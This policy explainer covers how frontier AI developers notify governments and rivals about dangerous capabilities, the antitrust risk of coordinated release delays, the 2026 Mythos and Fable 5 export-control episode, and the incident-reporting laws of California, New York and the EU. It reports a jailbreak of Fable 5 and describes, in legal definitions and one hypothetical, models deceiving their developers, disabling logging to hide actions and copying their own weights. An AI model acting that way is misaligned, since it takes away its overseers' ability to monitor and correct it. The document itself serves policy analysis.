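# Warning governments and rival developers about dangerous AI findings, and the antitrust risk of pausing together

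## Who needs to be warned, and why competition law matters

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models before releasing them. Some tests reveal dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or at helping someone build a biological weapon. A developer that finds one may need to tell a government, other developers, or both, and may have only days to do it. An agreed route for such a warning is called a notification channel. Governments and companies have set up several and proposed more.

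AI developers are competitors, and US antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to do together. A company can often warn a rival about a danger without much legal risk. But if the two then agree on how both will respond, for instance by delaying their next models, that agreement may be illegal.

### Developer A and developer B

In a hypothetical case, developer A is testing an unreleased model. In one internal test, the model breaks into a copy of a well-defended company network, completing every step without human help. A's staff had not expected this for another year. They also have reason to think developer B's next model will be able to do the same, because B trains at a similar scale and its researchers have published on the method that seems to have caused the jump. A's model has harmed no one so far. B has announced that it will release its model in six weeks, and it may not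 know that the model could have this ability.

A could start with a government testing institute. In the United States, this is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that began as the US AI Safety Institute (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Its official name changed again after President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", an order reported in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The office's tasks include evaluating cyber, biological and chemical risks and coordinating with the defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies, according to NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. So CAISI could check A's result and alert the people who defend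 government networks. It could also test B's model, if B has an agreement with it and hands the model over.

The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the government's science and technology department. It also tests frontier models before release and also has to ask developers for access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill.

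A regulator can compel a developer to act. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Through it, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order its maker to restrict or withdraw it. The United States has no federal regulator devoted to frontier AI. The closest equivalent is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both consumer protection and antitrust law. The FTC opened an inquiry into Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety practices in the autumn of 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator launches broad investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI over AI safety* (2026). The FTC is therefore an awkward recipient for A's warning, because it might act on the danger but could also investigate A and object to any arrangement between A and B.

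B could probably act fastest. It can run A's test on its own model, strengthen its safeguards and, if necessary, hold the release. But B could also learn something useful about A's progress from the warning. To limit this, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose that developers tell one another about risks, incidents and safeguards, but give details of training and deployment only to governments. B would then learn that a model had broken into a network and how A tested it, but not what architecture, data or computing power was behind it. Kolt and colleagues concede that the line is hard to draw, since a good method for controlling a model can also be commercially valuable. Under their scheme, B would receive information only if it also contributed some.

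Finally, A could tell the public. Companies could then patch their systems, and legislators could ask B what it intends to do. A public statement would also reach B without private contact between the rivals. But a detailed announcement might show attackers what to try.

Each of these choices has downsides for A. Kolt and colleagues list the loss of commercial secrets, damage to reputation, exposure to lawsuits, and the risk of being the only company to come forward. They add that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. Staying silent is also risky. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that the FTC inquiry came amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents.

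### Why the time is short

A warning helps B most if it arrives while B can still act on it. Suppose A needs a week to repeat the test and rule out a fluke, and B needs four weeks to test its own model and build safeguards. If B plans to release in six weeks, A has one week left to decide whom to tell, agree on the wording and get its lawyers' approval. With only four weeks until B's release, the warning would come too late even if A's lawyers approved it immediately.

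Rapid capability gains shrink this margin, because B reaches the same ability sooner after A does. There is no good public measure of the gap between two leading developers, but the AI Security Institute has measured how far the developers just behind them trail in cyber abilities. It compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If A's discovery followed the same pattern, a model with a similar ability could be free to download about half a year after A released its own, whatever B decided to do, and no one could recall it once people had copied it. The comparison covers only cyber abilities, so the gap for biological risks could be quite different.

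Faster progress also produces more findings. A developer that trains a much stronger model every three months faces A's problem up to four times as often as one that does so yearly. A single large jump can also carry a model past several capability thresholds at once, which are levels of dangerous ability that a policy or law sets in advance and that trigger extra duties. The recipients of warnings also have to keep up. The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The gaps it identified in the UK's arrangements included powers to obtain access to models, mandatory incident reporting and the power to stop a model.

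### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities, the first two of which people often confuse. The brief comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It describes information sharing as a continuing, usually voluntary exchange about threats, weaknesses and capabilities. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated authority that a defined event has happened. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it. The table below follows the Forum's comparison and adds the invented case in the last row.

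| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing, usually before any harm | After a defined event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between companies, researchers and governments, both ways | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
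| A and B | A tells B and CAISI what its test showed | A's model gets out and breaks into a real network, and A notifies the authority | A shuts the model down and helps the network's owner |

A's discovery belongs in the first column. It is a test result, not an incident, and the Forum counts dangerous capabilities among the things its members share voluntarily. The Forum also prefers voluntary channels for near misses and other early signs of trouble, because it thinks a broad reporting duty would overwhelm officials with minor notices and make companies wary of talking informally. For example, A's lawyers would soon want to approve every phone call to CAISI if a call could trigger a formal reporting duty.

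That is a reasonable worry, but it comes from a body whose members would have to file the reports. The Forum's approach also leaves the earliest and most useful kind of warning to A's discretion. Kolt and colleagues would go further and have developers report near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities to governments, other participating developers and independent experts, under either a voluntary or a legal scheme. They don't settle when developers should report. The trigger could be a fixed number of days before release or a capability threshold, which they note may be harder to define.

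The Forum objects to deadlines so short that a company must explain the cause of an incident before it has had time to investigate. Letting companies send a brief notice first and their analysis later would meet most of that objection. It would also suit A, because A knows what its model did long before it understands the cause.

A report also achieves little if the recipient can't act on it. The Forum advises building the capacity to respond, meaning named staff and rehearsed procedures, at the same time as the duty to report. For A's warning, CAISI would need someone who can assess the test result this week, and B would need someone with the authority to hold a release.

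### Promises and duties

Whether A must warn anyone depends on whether it has promised to or is legally required to. An authority can enforce a legal duty, and California, New York and the EU have laws that set reporting deadlines for certain events. If A breaks a voluntary commitment, it mostly risks its reputation.

Many of the arrangements developers have joined are voluntary. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said CAISI would evaluate the companies' models before release. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way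 to enforce it. TechSpot reported that companies could apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl, comes closer to A's problem. Nine heads of state and government and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it in Paris on 9 November 2026. They commit themselves to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, and recognize the value of timely news about serious incidents and "material precursor signals of serious harm", including between AI companies. A's test result would arguably be such a signal. But the declaration sets no deadline and names no recipient, and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The United States, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, so A could not hold B to the declaration if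 B were one of those three companies. Google DeepMind and Meta did, however, join the other member companies of the Frontier Model Forum in signing a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information about frontier AI risks.

Companies can set up voluntary arrangements in weeks and change them when the risks change, and engineers may speak more freely when they can't be penalized for what they say. Kolt and colleagues suggest ways to make these voluntary promises firmer, including a deposit that each developer pays on joining and gets back over time if it takes part in good faith. They suggest that a legal regime include a safe harbor, which would protect a company from liability for what it discloses under the scheme.

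The difference also matters for competition law. If A and B both hold back a model voluntarily, someone may ask whether they agreed to, whereas neither needs an understanding with the other if a law orders them both to do it.

### What counts as an agreement

The main US rule on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost any business deal, but the Supreme Court decided long ago that only unreasonable restraints are illegal, as the FTC explains in a guide to the antitrust laws. Anyone bringing a case against A and B would therefore need to show that they had an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

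The FTC's guidance on price fixing describes an agreement as "written, verbal, or inferred from conduct", and says that each company must generally set its prices and other competitive terms on its own. A new model's release date is plausibly one of those terms. But similar conduct alone is not enough to establish an agreement. The FTC's *Competition Counts* gives the example of wheat farmers, whose prices all rise when a drought cuts the supply, without any agreement between them.

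The same reasoning applies to A and B. If UK AISI publishes a warning about models of this kind, and each company reads it and decides alone to delay, they have behaved like the wheat farmers. If A sends B its test results but says nothing about its own plans, and B then delays, there is still no evident agreement, though a court might look at what else the companies communicated. Now suppose A's chief executive calls B's and says that A will wait until March if B does. B's chief executive makes no promise, but both companies wait until March. An enforcer could well infer an agreement from that, and it would still be an agreement even though both companies meant well.

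Courts then ask whether the agreement is unreasonable, and they have two main ways of deciding. Under the per se rule, certain agreements among competitors are illegal whatever their justification. The FTC gives price fixing, bid rigging and market division as the clear cases. According to an older speech on the FTC's website, once someone has proved that such an agreement exists, the court rules without considering its actual effects or the reasons for it. If a joint delay fell under this rule, A could not defend itself by showing how dangerous its model was.

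Other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The FTC looks at the nature of the agreement, the harm that could follow, and whether the companies reasonably need the agreement to achieve those benefits. For example, it challenged a national association of arbitrators over a professional code that banned nearly all advertising, and the association changed its rules. But the FTC accepts that competitors may adopt reasonable ethical codes to protect the public. A shared rule that every developer tests for network attacks before release looks something like such a code. A shared release date is harder to treat as one, because it removes a way in which A and B compete, and the FTC counts reduced innovation among the harms it tries to prevent.

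Safety is an awkward defense even under the more flexible test, because that test counts only benefits to competition, and avoiding the risk that models break into hospitals is not one. Much would depend on which rule a court applied. A joint delay resembles an agreement to limit output, so earlier court decisions on output limits would carry weight. With one week left, A's lawyers would probably tell it to send B the test results and leave out its own release plans.

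## Claude Mythos and voluntary early access for the US government

Anthropic faced a real version of A's problem in the spring of 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks that exploited them. The company told the government, gave the model to a group of firms that could fix the flaws, and withheld it from the public. About two months later, the government forced the model's successors off the market.

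### The disclosure in April

Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a program that lets organizations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The eleven outside partners at launch included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than a week later, 99 percent of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

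Anthropic also briefed senior officials across the US government, Defense One (2026) reported in April. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the briefings, saying "the government has to know about this stuff". Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* also mentions briefings in the UK.

But a briefing is less useful than access to the model. Anthropic told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks, power plants and other essential services, what Mythos could do. Axios reported on 21 April 2026, in *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, that CISA was not among the more than 40 organizations with access. Two weeks after the announcement, the agency therefore knew about the danger but could not use the model to look for security flaws in the systems it protects.

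### What the CAISI agreements provide

CAISI's agreements with developers are meant to give the government access as well as information. MeriTalk reported that those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024 and that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, a month after the Mythos announcement. In late June, the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for review (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

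NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which developers let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, because testers may otherwise miss how much a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. CAISI runs the tests, in classified settings if necessary, and experts from other agencies can take part. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

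The announcement mentions no deadline for handing over a model, no duty to report a surprising result and no penalty for leaving the agreements. It says the agreements support information sharing and "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI confirmed developer A's result and suggested stronger safeguards, A could ignore the advice and release the model. CAISI could not stop it, because no US law requires developers to get approval before a release.

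However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls. A developer that shares a worrying result with CAISI's testers is therefore also telling a department that can use those controls to restrict the model, as Anthropic learned in June.

The UK AI Security Institute, which also depends on developers' consent, was among the groups that tried to break the safeguards on Anthropic's next model before its June launch.

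### The 30-day executive order

The Mythos announcement changed White House policy. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement alarmed officials in an administration that had until then resisted most safety measures. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it that day because he objected to parts of it, according to Roll Call (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted 14 days. On 2 June, Trump signed a version with 30 days.

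The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells several agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If so, it could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are therefore counted back from the first limited release, which may come long before the public one. If the framework had existed in the spring, the government could have had access to Mythos Preview from about 8 March, 30 days before Anthropic announced the model and its Glasswing partners. The government would also help choose the trusted partners under the framework.

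Only cyber abilities count toward the "covered" label. CAISI can test a model for biological risks under its own agreements, but a model dangerous only in that way would not qualify for the 30-day arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests and a threshold that the agencies set. The order also says that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

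Developers can decline to hand over a model but can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that they may never learn the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected, "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all."

The agencies finished the framework in August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it and would show the details only to participating companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of its provisions, including secure storage for the models, detailed logs of who uses them, and a review by officials from several parts of the administration.

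Those precautions are reasonable, since a government copy of a dangerous model is one more copy that could be stolen. The secrecy about the threshold is harder to justify. It may keep adversaries from learning which abilities worry the NSA most, but it also keeps developers outside the process from writing internal rules such as "call the government when a model passes this test." The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

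Thirty days of early access is also short for a model that requires months of repairs to other systems. Any developer may offer longer access on its own, but an agreement among several developers to do so could raise the antitrust problems that a bill in Congress tries to address.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. A small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and the public got Fable 5, which had much stronger ones. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times and officials had not objected. Government testers had also worked on Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had done most of what a company could do under a voluntary system, although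 the 30-day framework was still two months away.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that got past its safeguards), and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and that he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

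Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so it had switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

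The directive made no exception for allies. Read literally, it would have covered the British officials who had helped test Fable's safeguards, so even the UK institute's access to an American model depends partly on the US government.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the Amazon researchers used the jailbreak to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders routinely need. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the jailbreak posed little danger,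 and it had shown Moussouris the report. Still, its comparison with other models is specific enough for others to repeat, whereas Lutnick's letter gave no details of the government's concern.

Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old safeguards did. According to Anthropic, the government's own testers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and those in place when the Commerce Department acted, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

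On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations. On 30 June, Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

OpenAI faced a milder form of the same pressure. DW reported around the time the controls ended that OpenAI had been asked to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just watched a competitor lose its best models in an afternoon. One person familiar with the Anthropic case called the result "a de-facto licensing regime" and told Axios that companies would not cross the White House. An administration official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first. The June order rules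 out mandatory licensing, but for the strongest models the current arrangement may now differ little from it.

The legal basis for the controls is doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and stood on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it asked for a process set out in a statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

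### What developers promise to tell

When the controls ended, Anthropic published new commitments to the government. If it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will "quickly investigate, triage, and notify appropriate government counterparts". It will also share the safeguards it builds in response and show officials its threat reports before publishing them. For models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, it promises to give the government expanded access before broad release and have its own staff help the government's evaluators.

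The promise to notify has no deadline, and Anthropic decides what counts as significant. The promise also covers only jailbreaks and misuse, not an unexpected ability like the one A found. Under Anthropic's commitments, the government would probably learn of such a result when it got early access, which could be weeks after Anthropic did.

Developers had made earlier disclosure promises in their safety policies. In its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it would notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than the company's baseline standard. Google DeepMind made a looser commitment in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, saying it would "aim to" share information with authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework emphasized publishing test results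 alongside major releases.

Those differences would matter to A. Anthropic's 2025 trigger depended on what protections a model needed, so a dangerous ability alone could set it off. Under Google DeepMind's wording, a company could make A's discovery, add safeguards it judged adequate, and tell no one. Publishing results at release, as OpenAI promised, would come too late to help B if B released first. All three companies write these policies themselves and have revised them more than once, so an official who relies on these promises has to check which version is in force.

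Anthropic has also begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft asks four things about a jailbreak:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that Amazon reported would score very low on the first, because weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale of this kind would have given Jassy, Bessent and Anthropic a way to argue about severity on 12 June. It would not have settled who does the scoring, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about that day.

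### Did telling the government lead to the restrictions?

Amazon's disclosure was the immediate cause. Anthropic had issued its own warnings earlier, and the government did not punish the company for them.

Anthropic's earlier openness probably made the restrictions more likely. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic had drawn attention to that bar by announcing that Mythos was too dangerous to release. A developer with an equally capable model and a quieter announcement might have attracted less scrutiny.

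Anthropic's openness about its partners also hurt it. In the spring it gave the government a list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos, which officials approved. It later told them it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the discovery damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, also reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed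 the jailbreak.

Some explanations have little to do with disclosure. The administration and Anthropic had been fighting for months over military uses of the company's models, and the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, denied that the dispute played any part. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. If that is right, Anthropic's mistake was how it responded to someone else's warning.

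The public evidence doesn't clearly separate these causes. It doesn't support calling disclosure the main one, since the jailbreak report, the dispute over fixing it and the distrust over partners all came closer to the decision. But Anthropic's openness clearly didn't protect it. The company had briefed officials, announced its release dates and let government testers attack its safeguards, yet by its own account it got only 90 minutes' notice.

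Anthropic lost its two best models for more than two weeks while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Herrera and Nolan described the controls as an existential threat to the company. Anthropic also ended up promising the government staff and computing power for joint testing and research.

The next developer's lawyers will notice all of this and might advise it to describe a result in milder terms, say less about its partners, or wait until it has a fix before calling anyone. Silence is a poor strategy after a release, because customers, cloud providers and investors also test models, and any of them can call officials in Washington, as Jassy did. A developer that reports first can at least explain the finding in its own words. Before a release, the developer may be the only one that knows, so silence can work, even though a warning would help others most at that point.

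### Time for defenders

Early notice still did some good. In the nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable, the companies behind much of the world's software could use Mythos to find and repair flaws before the public had a model built on comparable abilities. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale in April, attackers would have received it on the same day as defenders, with nearly all of the vulnerabilities it had found still open. Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised the company's approach as "public-spirited".

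The benefit was uneven because CISA did not have the model in the first weeks, and many foreign governments and businesses were asking for it. The June order is meant to make better use of the next warning by setting up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of essential services can check reported vulnerabilities, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. Anthropic has promised to take part.

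Other people got most of the benefit from those nine weeks, while Anthropic bore much of the burden, which gives a developer less reason to warn the government. The government could narrow that gap without new legislation, for instance by promising to show a developer its evidence and allow a few days for a reply before restricting a model, except in an emergency. A legal duty to report, such as those California, New York and the EU impose for certain events, works differently because it also penalizes silence.

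## What California, New York and the EU require developers to report

In California, New York and the EU, the legal duty to report mostly begins after a model has hurt someone or broken into something. Developer A's model has so far done neither, so A could usually say nothing for weeks or months without breaking the law.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December on the condition that legislators amend it to follow California's law more closely. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it applies from 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has covered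 new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or recall a model until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The table below compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the EU's rules, including a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply.

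| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Developers covered | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Reportable event | A "critical safety incident", of four kinds | The same four kinds | A "serious incident", such as a death or a serious cybersecurity breach |
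| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests, but the state can pass reports to other officials | The same | The Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information |
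| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Due without any incident | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same | Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk criteria, and a report on the model by release |

The EU can impose much larger fines than California or New York. The two states can fine only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million, or 3 percent. A smaller developer that trains a big enough model must still report incidents in both states, but neither state can fine it for failing to do so.

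### Four kinds of incident

California and New York use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

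A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

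Only the deception clause can apply when no one has suffered harm. If thieves copied a developer's most dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until it led to an injury or a catastrophe. The wording on cyberattacks may also exclude some serious attacks. If a criminal closely directed a model through an attack on a power grid, the attack would arguably fall outside the definition because it had "meaningful human oversight", even though the damage would be the same as if the model had acted alone.

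The deception clause excludes tests designed to elicit deception. But suppose A's engineers are using the new model for ordinary programming and notice that it switched off a logging tool to hide its actions. A would have to report this if the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which A would be the first to judge.

The two states would then give A different amounts of time to report. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident. New York's 72 hours start either then or once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If A's engineers found suspicious logs on a Monday, A might have to report to New York by Thursday. In California, A could argue that it discovered the incident only when its investigation confirmed it. If that took three weeks, the report would be due on day 36. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*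 (2025) reports that New York's legislative leaders won this change from Hochul, who had proposed California's version.

Both states let a developer amend its report later, so it doesn't need to understand everything before the deadline. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. This shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so A's test result would not trigger it even if B's planned release were a day away.

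### What else the states can learn

Large developers must also send summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A model can be dangerous before its release, for example if it evades human monitoring while working on the developer's computers. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer uses another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can specify that schedule, while in New York the state has to agree to it.

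Each large developer also has to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the states can fine a developer that breaks its own framework. This gives legal force to some of the voluntary promises described earlier. If a framework published under SB 53 includes a promise to notify the government, like the one Anthropic made in 2025, the developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it. But the developer can remove the promise if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. The requirement to follow a framework also doesn't oblige a company to report dangerous test results if it never promised to.

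California's SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from such a risk. An engineer who ran A's test might therefore be legally protected for reporting something that A itself does not have to report. This protection would not cover telling B. Davis Polk notes that New York's law has no such whistleblower protection.

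The California office that receives incident reports must review them and can forward them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. SB 53 doesn't give the office the power to stop a model or a procedure for warning other developers. Those developers would see at most an anonymized annual summary, which California will start publishing in 2027 and New York in 2028.

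New York's office can write rules, and the New York State Senate text lets it consider more reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It might use that power to require developers to report dangerous test results, though a developer could argue that such a rule goes beyond what the legislature intended.

Either state can let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of its own, but Davis Polk noted in the spring that none existed. Three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would each create a Commerce Department regulator that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If one became law, officials could learn of a result like A's from their own tests. One of the three, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

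### The EU's deadlines and model reports

The EU rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the two states' threshold. The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the criteria or the developer learns that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends. The Commission learns from the notice that a powerful model exists or is coming, but the notice need not include what the model did in a test like A's.

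Article 55 of the Act (European Union, 2024) also requires these developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage of the Act, refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use", so an accident in A's laboratory could count. But a serious incident normally involves actual harm. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* lists the harms covered by the Act's parallel rules for high-risk AI systems: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

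The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code of practice sets reporting deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the other harms. The five-day category includes a model copying its own weights out of the company. One reason to set a shorter deadline for a breach than for a death is that a breach can spread to other victims while the developer is writing its report.

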